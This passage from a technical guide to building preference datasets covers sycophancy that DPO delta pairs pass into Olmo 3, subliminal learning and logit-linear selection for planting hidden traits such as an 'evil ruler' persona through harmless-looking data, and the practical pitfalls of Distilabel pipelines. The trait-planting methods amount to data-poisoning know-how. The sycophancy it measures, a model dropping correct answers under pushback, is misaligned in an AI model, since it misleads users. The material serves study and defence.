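| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
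| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Five datasets, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The reward filter alone gave the worst result, although it had improved each dataset separately. Pooling the datasets probably caused the drop, since it brought in HelpSteer2's weaker prompts and a lot of code. Without the reward filter, the rest of the recipe also fell short of TuluDPO, so UltraMix needed both more reliable labels and better-chosen prompts.

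## Traits passed from the data-making models to the trained model

Correct preference labels can still help teach a model unwanted behavior. The best-documented case is sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces it through the training of Olmo 3 7B, the chat model whose preference data combines delta pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. Training on this data made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, although the data contained almost no conversations of that kind.

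### Giving way under pushback

The test is a two-turn conversation. The user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and the model answers correctly. The user then objects, for instance with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues averaged it over 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer.

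| Olmo 3 7B | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| After DPO on the delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| After DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 33.0% |

Tülu 3 8B shows the same contrast. Training on its original preference pairs, which a judge picked from the responses of a large pool of models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, as in Olmo 3's delta pairs, the rate rose to 27.0%.

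After DPO, how often Olmo 3 gave way depended heavily on the wording of the objection, ranging from never for one of the 11 objections to 92% of the time for another. None of the 11 names an alternative answer, but Blank and colleagues also tried six that do, such as "But isn't the answer B?" Olmo 3 gave way to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left little room for a rise, and 96.7% after it. Tülu 3's rate started lower, at 71.4%, and fell to 59.7% after training on the Qwen3 pairs. The delta pairs therefore made both models more likely to drop an answer when told it was wrong, but there is no sign that they made either model more likely to adopt a wrong answer the user proposed. Several of the 11 objections are orders to correct the answer, so part of the increase may be better instruction-following.

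### What the pairs contain

Taken individually, the preference pairs in Olmo 3's dataset discourage agreement with users' false claims. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the chosen response did not accept a false correction in any of them. Blank and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how much each response in all 259,786 pairs agreed with a view the user had expressed. About 6% of responses agreed, and rejected responses did so slightly more often than chosen ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

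### Fifteen more models

The two generators, however, give way at different rates themselves, Qwen3 32B in 13.6% of conversations and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%. To test whether this difference was responsible, Blank and colleagues had nine models from three families answer the prompts of the delta pairs again, combined the answers into new datasets and trained 15 more versions of Olmo 3. The table shows some of the results, including those for the original pair.

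| Chosen over rejected | Generators' own rates | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B over 4B | 13.6% and 6.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% and 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
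| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |

The logarithm of the ratio between the generators' sycophancy rates accounts for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A high rate in the chosen generator does not by itself produce a highly sycophantic model. OLMo 2 7B has a much higher rate than Qwen3 32B, but it produced a much less sycophantic model because the model it was paired with also has a high rate. Model size does not fully explain the results either. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and using it as the chosen generator produced the more sycophantic trained model.

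The last two rows show the opposite pattern, though. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing it doubled the trained model's rate of sycophancy. All the extreme ratios involve Qwen3 0.6B, and without the six pairs that include it, the same published rates give an R² of only about 0.2. The ratio is therefore useful for detecting large mismatches but unreliable for small ones.

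The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that reversed the labels on the original pairs and changed nothing else. The trained model's rate was 38.1% with the original labels (35% in the paper's main text) and 0.6% with the reversed ones. Reversing the labels also cut the model's MMLU score from 56.3% to 39.3%, so it is not a solution.

### Why DPO learns a ratio

Suppose one generator, C, writes every chosen response and another, R, writes every rejected one. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that they give to a response $y$ to some prompt. Now take a pair of responses, $a$ and $b$, with the labels removed. Either C wrote $a$ and R wrote $b$, which has probability $p_C(a)\,p_R(b)$, or the reverse happened, which has probability $p_C(b)\,p_R(a)$. The probability that $a$ is the chosen response is therefore

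$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b) + p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log\,(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. DPO uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model to its reference as the reward, so with unlimited data it would arrive at

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

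The formula has no term for quality, so training makes a response more likely if C writes it more often than R does, whatever the reason. SPIN's result is the special case in which R is an earlier version of the model being trained.

If the training data had included pushback, a model that gives way 12.5% of the time would change by different amounts depending on the pair of generators. With $\beta = 1$, choosing Qwen3 32B over 0.6B would multiply the odds of giving way by about 26 and raise the rate to 79%. Choosing OLMo 2 7B over 32B would multiply the odds by only 2.3 and raise the rate to 25%. SFT on the chosen responses does not use the ratio between the two generators, so it would pull the model towards the chosen generator's own rate, which is 13.6% for Qwen3 32B and 46.4% for OLMo 2 7B. Under SFT, the OLMo data would therefore raise the rate more than the Qwen3 data.

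The real data has almost no pushback, so the model must be generalising from differences in ordinary answers. Blank and colleagues use the generators' sycophancy rates as a stand-in for those differences but do not identify the differences themselves.

Tests of other training methods support the role of contrast. Like DPO, the alternatives KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. They gave rates of 32% to 45%, although the highest, from one version of APO, is unreliable because almost half of that model's replies contained no readable answer. SFT on the chosen responses gave 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

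When Qwen3 32B wrote all the chosen responses, changing only the model that wrote the rejected ones moved the trained model's rate of this trait from 38.1% to 15.8%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen responses drives performance and that the rejected responses matter less. That may hold for benchmark scores, but not for this trait.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through data that has no visible connection with it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers use a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a teacher model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes anything that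 refers to the trait. The researchers use SFT to train a student, a copy of the original model without the system prompt, on these lists. After training, the student names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

The effect is strong only when teacher and student share a base model. According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in one direction, and the student learns the same shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. A student with a different base model represents cats by a different direction, so it learns little from the numbers.

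Traits can pass between models that don't share a base, though the effect was much weaker in two 2026 studies. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of tests with small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in their initial weights and in the order of their training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a Qwen teacher named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers did so in a few percent.

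Olmo 3 has a different base model from the Qwen3 models that wrote its delta pairs, so this form of subliminal learning is unlikely to explain its sycophancy. Olmo 3 was also trained on ordinary text, which earlier experiments found to pass traits between model families more readily than numbers do. The main similarity between the two cases is that no single example shows the trait.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA) but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% when tested with none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer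 when training all the weights of a small model, so training all the weights does not always prevent it. Olmo 3's sycophancy appeared when all its weights were trained, and it showed up in new conversations.

### A trait carried by labels alone

Preference labels can also pass on a trait, even when the responses are on-policy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt without any mention of animals. A second copy, acting as judge, computed the log-probability of each list with and without an instruction to love cats. The list whose log-probability rose most with the instruction became the chosen response, and the one whose log-probability rose least became the rejected response. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and reversing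 the labels lowered it by 7.9.

The effect was weaker for pandas, and the judge and the student were the same model. The judge also supplied probabilities, whereas most judges in practice give their labels as written verdicts. The experiment is still a warning about using one model as both judge and starting point, as self-rewarding methods do.

### Logit-linear selection: many weak signals

Ordinary preference data can carry traits as well. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing dataset and a system prompt $s$ that describes some behaviour, such as always answering in Spanish. Their method, logit-linear selection, scores each pair by how much the system prompt strengthens a model's preference for the chosen response:

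$$\Delta = \big[\log p(y_w \mid x, s) - \log p(y_l \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

If the two log-probabilities are −120 and −110 without the system prompt and −118 and −111 with it, the score is −7 − (−10) = 3. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains another model on them without the system prompt, and that model then behaves somewhat as if it had been given the prompt. Models trained on pairs that contain no Spanish began to answer in Spanish, and the method also worked for animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona. The selected pairs can also affect models from other families, which number lists affect only weakly.

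Nearly every pair has a tiny positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour, and selection makes these effects add up. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards a trait by 0.01 on average, with random variation of 1 from pair to pair. Over 1,000 pairs, the total push is 10, which is smaller than the random variation of about 32. Over 100,000 pairs, the push grows to 1,000, while the random variation grows only to about 316. Reading individual pairs would reveal nothing in either case. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, therefore argue that an audit has to examine the dataset as a whole.

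### Why filtering barely helped

If a minority of pairs caused Olmo 3's sycophancy, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues looked for such pairs in two ways. The first compares the model's internal activations on the test questions before and after DPO, then removes the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ most in the direction of that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce Olmo 3's sycophancy.

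The second method was logit-linear selection, with a system prompt about yielding to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta pairs raised the rate less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did, and removing the highest-scoring pairs did not help. The same procedure worked on an older, more varied preference dataset. Selecting pairs makes little difference when one generator wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, because the signal is then spread over nearly all the pairs.

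The trait becomes more common with more training data. Models trained on random sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 delta pairs showed it at rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 33.0%. A developer can lower the rate by training on far fewer pairs, but the model then learns less of everything else.

### Lost diversity

Models' responses also become less varied during post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt from every stage of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the average over 15 tasks as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

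| | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity during SFT, which used responses from only two models. The chat model started from this less diverse model. SFT on responses from a wider range of sources restored some of the diversity, but DPO then removed it again. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources explains the difference, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

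Some of the lost diversity is welcome, because a model that gives fewer wrong answers also gives less varied ones. On one programming test, 38% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from having fewer wrong answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% came from correct answers becoming more alike. A judge also preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the post-trained models' stories resembled one another much more.

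Human labels would not prevent this. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF greatly over-represent majority preferences. If 60% of people prefer one of two equally likely responses, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model under the formula for $\pi_r$ multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and gives that response 98% of the time. A judge model may increase this over-representation if its labels are more uniform than a crowd's, but Karouzos and colleagues did not compare judge labels with human ones.

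The loss can be avoided at some stages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that SFT can bring them closer to it in both cases.

### Copied style

A model trained on another model's text picks up that model's sentence patterns. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify which of several teacher models had produced a student model's training data. Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but the student tended to use similar sequences of parts of speech to its teacher's. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also finds that students reproduce their teachers' characteristic syntax, even after formatting markers are removed.

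Those experiments used imitation, but Blank and colleagues' retrained models show that preference pairs can also pass on style. Their MMLU test allowed only 16 tokens per answer. Olmo 3 failed to give a readable choice on 1.9% of questions before DPO, and on 42.9% after DPO with Qwen3 0.6B's responses chosen over Qwen3 14B's. Blank and colleagues attribute this mostly to a wordy style inherited from the small model, which made Olmo 3 run out of tokens before reaching the answer.

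### What a dataset builder can do

The easiest precaution is to run the pushback test on the candidate generators before they generate any data. The published results support using it to catch extreme pairs such as Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Blank and colleagues also suggest pairing chosen and rejected generators with similar rates, but they did not test this remedy, and their results are discouraging. Models trained on the three datasets whose generators' rates were within about a quarter of each other had rates of 6.6%, 21.9% and 24.5%.

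Mixing generators has better support. The judged pairs, which came from a pool of 23 models, raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate much less than the delta pairs did, and Tülu 3's varied pairs lowered its rate. Both datasets also used a judge, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from mixing. Curci and colleagues tested mixtures without a judge, but measured benchmark scores, not sycophancy. Mixing also cannot cancel out a trait that better models show more often.

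The remaining step is to test the trained model against its own SFT version, using several kinds of objection, including ones that name a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues found the problem this way, and the test works whatever the cause. However, the developer has to think of the trait beforehand. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says the existing methods for preventing subliminal learning also require this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called SALVE that might remove this requirement by using a preference dataset to find a system prompt that describes its hidden trait. SALVE recovered sycophancy and misalignment from pairs that logit-linear selection had picked to carry them, which is easier than finding an unknown trait in a dataset like Olmo 3's.

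## Building a preference dataset with Distilabel

Distilabel is an open-source Python library for generating text with language models and having other models judge it. Argilla, a company that made tools for reviewing data, published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The code repository dates from October 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and Argilla became part of Hugging Face in 2024. The user writes a short program that specifies which models write the responses, which model judges them and how the scores become pairs. The library's code determines other details that can affect the labels, such as what happens to ties.

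### A dataset as a graph of steps

A Distilabel program, called a pipeline, consists of steps. Each step takes rows of data, adds or changes columns and passes the rows on. Argilla explains that the way the developer connects the steps determines the order in which they run. One step can feed several others, so a pipeline can branch into a graph.

A task is a step that calls a language model. It contains the prompt and the code that turns the model's reply into columns. A separate connector handles communication with the model, so a developer can try another judge by changing one argument. Ecosyste.ms' *distilabel*, a copy of the project's front page, lists connectors for commercial services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and for programs such as vLLM and Ollama that run open models on the developer's own machines.

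Distilabel processes rows in batches, so the judge can rate one batch while the generators work on the next. Some steps, such as grouping prompts by topic, need every row at once. Distilabel calls these global steps and runs them only after all the batches have arrived.

The finished pipeline returns a collection of datasets, called a distiset, which the developer can upload to Hugging Face with one line of code. The upload includes a file describing the pipeline that anyone can use to rerun it with a single command.

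### One row through the tutorial

Argilla's official tutorial, *Generate a preference dataset*, builds preference pairs from a small public set of prompts. Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B generate the responses, and Llama 3 70B judges them. The sketch below condenses the pipeline, leaving out the imports and using names in capitals in place of the models' full names.

```python
def connect(name):
    return InferenceEndpointsLLM(
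        model_id=name,
        generation_kwargs={"max_new_tokens": 512, "temperature": 0.7},
    )

with Pipeline(name="pairs") as pipeline:
    prompts = LoadDataFromHub(repo_id="argilla/10Kprompts-mini")
    writers = [TextGeneration(llm=connect(m)) for m in (LLAMA_8B, MIXTRAL)]
    group = GroupColumns(
        columns=["generation", "model_name"],
        output_columns=["generations", "generation_models"],
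    )
    judge = UltraFeedback(aspect="overall-rating", llm=connect(LLAMA_70B))
    pairs = FormatTextGenerationDPO()

    prompts >> writers >> group >> judge >> pairs

distiset = pipeline.run()
```

The table follows one of the tutorial's examples, the question "What's the capital of Spain?", through these steps.

| Step | Columns it adds | Contents in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Load | `instruction`, `topic` | The question and its subject |
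| Generate, once per model | `generation`, `model_name` | "Madrid" from Llama 3 8B; "Barcelona" from Mixtral |
| Group | `generations`, `generation_models` | Both responses in one list, both model names in another |
| Judge | `ratings`, `rationales`, `model_name` | 5 and 1, a reason for each, and the judge's name |
| Format | `prompt`, `prompt_id`, `chosen`, `rejected`, and the model and rating for each | "Madrid" (5) over "Barcelona" (1) |

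The two generators run in parallel branches, and the grouping step combines their responses so that the judge receives both. The formatting step then applies the best-against-worst rule, taking the highest-rated response as chosen and the lowest-rated one as rejected. It makes one pair per prompt, however many responses the judge has rated. The chosen and rejected fields each contain the user's question and the response, in the format that chat training software expects.

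The sketch differs from the tutorial in one column name. The tutorial puts the generators' names in a column called `model_names`, but according to Argilla's *FormatTextGenerationDPO*, the formatting step uses them only if the column is called `generation_models`. With the tutorial's name, the pairs do not record which model wrote the chosen response. A developer needs that record to check whether one generator wrote most of the chosen responses.

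The judging task adapts the UltraFeedback method. It can rate responses on one of the four original aspects or, as in the tutorial, give them an overall rating, an option Argilla added. The overall rating takes one judge call per prompt, while rating all four aspects would take four calls and an extra step to average the results.

The tutorial is a demonstration, and some of its settings are poor choices for a real dataset. The judge belongs to the same model family as one of the generators, so it may favor that generator's responses. A temperature of 0.7 adds randomness to the judge's ratings, so a second run may label the same pair differently. The limit of 512 tokens can also cut long responses short, and if the judge gives a truncated response a lower rating, that rating partly reflects the limit. In another user's published dataset on Hugging Face, made with a similar pipeline, the first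 response stops partway through its third step.

The tutorial's sample output also contains several spurious features. Asked for the top cities in Spain, Llama listed ten and put their names in bold, while Mixtral listed seven in plain text. Mixtral's response begins with a stray space. If Mixtral always adds this space, Llama never does, and the judge prefers Llama in 70% of pairs, the space alone predicts the label 70% of the time. Some chat formats remove such spaces before training, but stripping them from the data is safer.

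### The order of the responses

Distilabel does not randomise the order in which the judge sees the responses. The code in Argilla's *Preference tasks*, from version 1.0.1, inserts them into the prompt in the order they arrive, and later versions seem to do the same. In the user's dataset on Hugging Face, Llama 3 8B comes first and Qwen2.5 7B second in every row shown, and the one judge prompt shown on the page uses the same order.

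Showing the judge the two models' responses in a fixed order turns position bias into a bias towards one model. In the earlier example, the judge picks the first response in 15 of every 100 pairs and the second in 5, regardless of quality. If Llama's response always comes first, Llama wins 15 of those 20 pairs instead of about 10. If the two models are otherwise evenly matched, Llama supplies 55% of the chosen responses and 45% of the rejected ones, so any trait found only in Llama's responses becomes slightly associated with being chosen.

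The remedy is to shuffle the responses before they reach the judge, and another official tutorial, Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, includes code for this. In the pipeline above, the shuffling would go between the grouping and judging steps, and it would have to reorder the model names to match the responses. Shuffling only makes the errors random. Judging both orders takes a second judging step and a step to average the ratings.

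### Tied ratings

Ties are common when a judge rates only two responses on a five-point scale. In the source code in Argilla's *Extra*, the formatting step takes the first response with the highest rating as chosen and the first with the lowest as rejected. If both responses have a 4, it therefore marks the first one as both chosen and rejected.

DPO gets no training signal from a row whose chosen and rejected responses are identical. The two log-ratios are equal, so the margin is always zero and the gradients from the two responses cancel. But the row still uses computation and weakens the average update. If 30% of rows are like this, the average DPO loss cannot fall below 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.21, however well the model learns the other pairs. Training methods that also imitate the chosen response would still learn from the row, even though that response was not preferred over a different one.

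With three or more generators, a partial tie for the top rating favors the tied model listed first. If models A, B and C appear in that order and receive ratings of 4, 4 and 2, A's response becomes the chosen one. If A and B tie for first place on 30% of prompts, A supplies the chosen response for all of them, when a fair split would give it half. Shuffling the responses fixes this too, because it randomizes which of the tied responses comes first.

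Early versions of Distilabel handled ties better. Argilla describes an option to keep tied pairs that was off by default, so the older code dropped them unless the developer asked for them. The newer formatting step has no such option. A filter after the pipeline restores the old behaviour:

```python
pairs = distiset["default"]["train"].filter(
    lambda row: row["chosen_rating"] is not None
    and row["chosen_rating"] > row["rejected_rating"]
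)
```

Some large developers also drop near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 team trained only on pairs in which the chosen response was clearly better. According to the paper, this is wasteful because a tie also gives information about quality, which the developer has already paid for. Standard DPO cannot use that information, however, so dropping ties makes sense for an ordinary Distilabel dataset.

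### Ratings that the code cannot read

The judge replies in text, so the judging task has to extract the ratings. In version 1.0.1, the code splits the reply at blank lines and looks in each part for a rating followed by a reason. It then takes the first whole number in the rating, so "5 (Excellent)" correctly becomes 5, but "4.5" becomes 4.

Small departures from the expected layout cause bigger problems. If the judge opens with a sentence like "Here are my ratings" and a blank line, the code counts that sentence as a verdict with no rating, so two responses end up with three ratings, such as none, 5 and 1. If the judge leaves out the blank line between its two verdicts, the code finds only the first. The formatting step then treats the first response as both the best and the worst, as it does with a tie, and gives no warning.

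A single missing rating can prevent a whole batch of rows from producing pairs. Python cannot compare a number with a missing value, so the formatting step fails, and Distilabel replaces that step's output for the entire batch with empty values. A log from October 2024 on Hugging Face (2024) shows this happening in a pipeline with the same structure as the tutorial's. The pipeline kept running and reported the problem only as a warning. If 1% of rows, scattered at random, lack a rating, about 40% of 50-row batches will contain at least one such row and produce no pairs.

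Setting the formatting step's batch size to 1 confines each failure to its own row. This adds little overhead because the step doesn't call a model. The filter above then removes the empty rows.

Such failures can affect every row, as in the user's dataset described earlier. Of the 20 rows on its page, 10 have no responses, none has a rating, and the chosen and rejected columns are empty. The cause may be the hosting service, which the tutorial describes as free but rate-limited. The pipeline still finished and published the dataset, so a completed run does not guarantee that the dataset contains any pairs.

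Later versions of Distilabel can require the judge to reply in JSON, a strict data format that a program can read reliably, but this does not make the ratings correct. Argilla's documentation for the task based on Cui and colleagues' method includes an example in which Llama 3.1 70B rates two answers to "How much is 2+2?" for helpfulness. The model gives "4" a rating of 1 and "and a car" a rating of 5, although in its written reasons it calls the first answer correct and the second irrelevant. The formatting step uses only the numbers, so it would mark "and a car" as the chosen response.

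The ratings come before the reasons here, as most did in the printed UltraFeedback example, and this order may have contributed to the mistake. A developer can look for similar cases by reading the reasons for a sample of the chosen responses.

### Human review and the UltraFeedback error

The tutorial also sends the rated responses to Argilla's review tool, also called Argilla, where people can read them and add their own ratings. This step branches off after the judge, parallel to the formatting step, so people's corrections do not change the pairs that the pipeline has already formatted. To use the corrections, the developer has to export the reviewed data and build new pairs from it.

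Argilla recommends looking at the data before training on it, which helped it find a scoring problem in UltraFeedback in late 2023. While preparing the dataset to train a chat model called Notus, the company's staff sorted the responses by overall score in the review tool and found some with the top score of 10 but very negative written critiques. A score of 1 had apparently turned into a 10 during processing.

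This error is worse than an ordinary wrong label because it scores the worst responses as the best. Suppose four responses have overall scores of 8, 7, 6 and 1. If the 1 becomes a 10, the worst response is chosen, and the label is wrong whichever of the other three the developer rejects. The first widely used DPO version of UltraFeedback, on which Zephyr was trained, included such pairs because its chosen responses were selected by overall score.

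In its corrected version, Argilla ignored the overall scores and chose the response with the highest average of the four aspect ratings, which the error did not affect. A later version also leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts, because developers use that benchmark to test finished models. The UltraFeedback team has since corrected the scores in the original dataset. The faulty scores may explain part of the small advantage that averaged ratings had over overall scores in the first UltraFeedback experiments.

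### Re-judging Intel's Orca pairs

Distilabel can also check existing pairs. Intel published a dataset of constructed pairs, with chosen responses from OpenAI's models and rejected ones from a Llama 2 model. Argilla had a judge model rate both responses in each pair and used the ratings to filter out about half the dataset.

Argilla reports that models trained on the new version outperformed those trained on the original. This fits later evidence that dropping disputed labels helps, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the judge, because Argilla combined the AI feedback with human curation.

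The cleaning tutorial repeats the judging on 20 of Intel's pairs. In the example it prints, the task is to convert a sentence about a football ground into a structured list of facts. Both responses contain the same two facts in slightly different wording. The chosen one gives only the list, while the rejected one starts with a cheerful offer to help and ends with an explanation. The prompt asks for a list, so the original label is reasonable, but a model learns more about style than accuracy from this pair.

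The tutorial's pipeline shuffles the two responses in each pair and stores the order of their original labels before the judge rates them. If the stored order is rejected then chosen, ratings of 3 and 5 match the original labels, while ratings of 5 and 3 contradict them. The pipeline stops after the rating step, so the developer must decide whether to drop the mismatched pairs or swap their labels. Dropping them is safer unless the judge is clearly more reliable than the original labels.

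### Running it on a million prompts

The largest dataset on the project's front page is OpenHermesPreferences, with about a million preference pairs. Its prompts come from OpenHermes-2.5, an existing collection of instructions and responses. Argilla and Hugging Face added responses from Mixtral 8x7B and Nous Hermes 2 Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model. PairRM, a small ranking model, then compared the new responses with the originals. The dataset has about 16 times as many prompts as UltraFeedback, and generating two new responses to each would take about two million model calls.

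At this size, interruptions are likely, and repeating finished work is expensive. Distilabel therefore caches the output of each step on disk. Since version 1.4.0, it can reuse that output even after the developer has changed other parts of the pipeline, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of distilabel*. To try a different judge, a developer can keep all the responses and generate only the new ratings. The developer can also turn off caching for a single step, for example to get fresh responses from one generator.

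Distilabel can also run several copies of a slow step, which it calls replicas. In the October 2024 log, both generators started on the same batch at the same moment and finished after five and six seconds, but the judge then took 14 seconds to rate it. If that batch is typical, the judge limits the speed of the pipeline, and three copies of it would keep up with the generators. Copies do not help when the provider limits the total number of requests.

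Memory often limits developers who run the models themselves. By default, Distilabel loads all the steps of a stage together, and a single graphics processor may not have room for both a generator and a judge. Argilla's *Load groups and execution stages* explains how to split the pipeline into stages, so that the generator can write every response and be unloaded before the judge loads. Another setting runs all the steps one after another. This takes longer because the judge no longer works while the generator is writing, but it lets large models run on modest hardware. Developers with several machines can spread a pipeline across them with Ray, a separate system for distributing computation.

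Distilabel can send requests to commercial models through a provider's batch service, which accepts many requests at once and returns the results later. OpenAI's batch service costs half the normal price. The delay rarely matters when building a dataset, because nobody is waiting for an individual response.

Large prompt collections also contain many near-duplicates. Distilabel can find these by comparing the words in the prompts or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both steps only mark the duplicates, so the developer must then filter them out. The code for the embedding step in Argilla's documentation has a flaw. It marks the close neighbours of every row, so when two prompts are nearly identical, it marks both, and filtering removes both instead of keeping one. The word-based step leaves the first copy unmarked.

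Distilabel pipelines can go beyond the tutorial's recipe. Version 1.4.0 added a task for making CLAIR pairs, and the library supports Magpie's method of generating prompts. Mistral AI's *Create a Mathematical Preference Dataset with distilabel* builds maths pairs using much the same steps as the official tutorial. A developer who has the correct answers would do better to add a custom step that checks the solutions against them.

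### Maintenance since 2025

The newest version of Distilabel on PyPI is 1.5.3, released in early 2025. The original authors have moved on to other projects, according to a notice on the project's front page. Community members now maintain it and are working towards the next release, with their latest fixes available on a development branch. According to a different notice, probably an earlier one, in a copy of the project indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the original team would provide no further features, fixes or updates.

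People still use the library. The pepy.tech statistics page *distilabel* lists 10,583 downloads in 30 days, though some came from automated systems. Over the latest quarter, version 1.5.3 made up 55% of downloads and 1.4.1 made up 34%. Version 1.5.3 fixed a fault that could make a pipeline hang when a step had several copies, or replicas, so upgrading is worthwhile for anyone who still uses 1.4.1 and wants replicas.

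The review tool is in a similar position. Its original authors have also moved on, and Argilla promises bug fixes but no new features.

The connectors are the parts most likely to stop working, because they depend on services and libraries that keep changing. Many providers and local model servers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a connector that uses this format is a fairly safe choice for newer models. The steps that group responses and format pairs depend on little outside the library, and their code is short enough to copy into another program if Distilabel no longer runs.

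## Other tools, and the cost and speed of large runs

A run over 100,000 prompts with four responses each requires 400,000 calls to generators and at least 100,000 to a judge. A 1% fault rate affects at least 5,000 calls, and a developer who notices only at the end has already paid for the whole run. Several tools besides Distilabel manage work on this scale. NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer builds a dataset column by column from a configuration. ServiceNow's SyGra (August 2025) runs a graph of steps written in YAML, a plain-text configuration format. Lexsi Labs' CuratorKIT (June 2026) logs a reason for every row it rejects. Meta's Matrix (2025) spreads the work over a cluster without a central coordinator.

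### What the tokens cost

Commercial services charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $k$ the number of responses to each, and $P$ and $R$ the lengths of a prompt and a response in tokens. The judge makes $c$ calls per prompt, reading $S$ tokens and writing $V$ tokens each time. With $g$ for the generator's price per token and $j$ for the judge's, the cost is

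$$C = N\big[k\,(P\,g_{\text{in}} + R\,g_{\text{out}}) + c\,(S\,j_{\text{in}} + V\,j_{\text{out}})\big].$$

If the judge sees all the responses in one prompt, $S = I + P + kR$, where $I$ is the length of its instructions.

This example assumes a run of 100,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, with four 500-token responses and one judging call per prompt. With 400 tokens of instructions, the judge reads 2,500 tokens per call. It is assumed to write 200 tokens, or 50 for each response. The prices below are round numbers for a cheap generator and a stronger judge.

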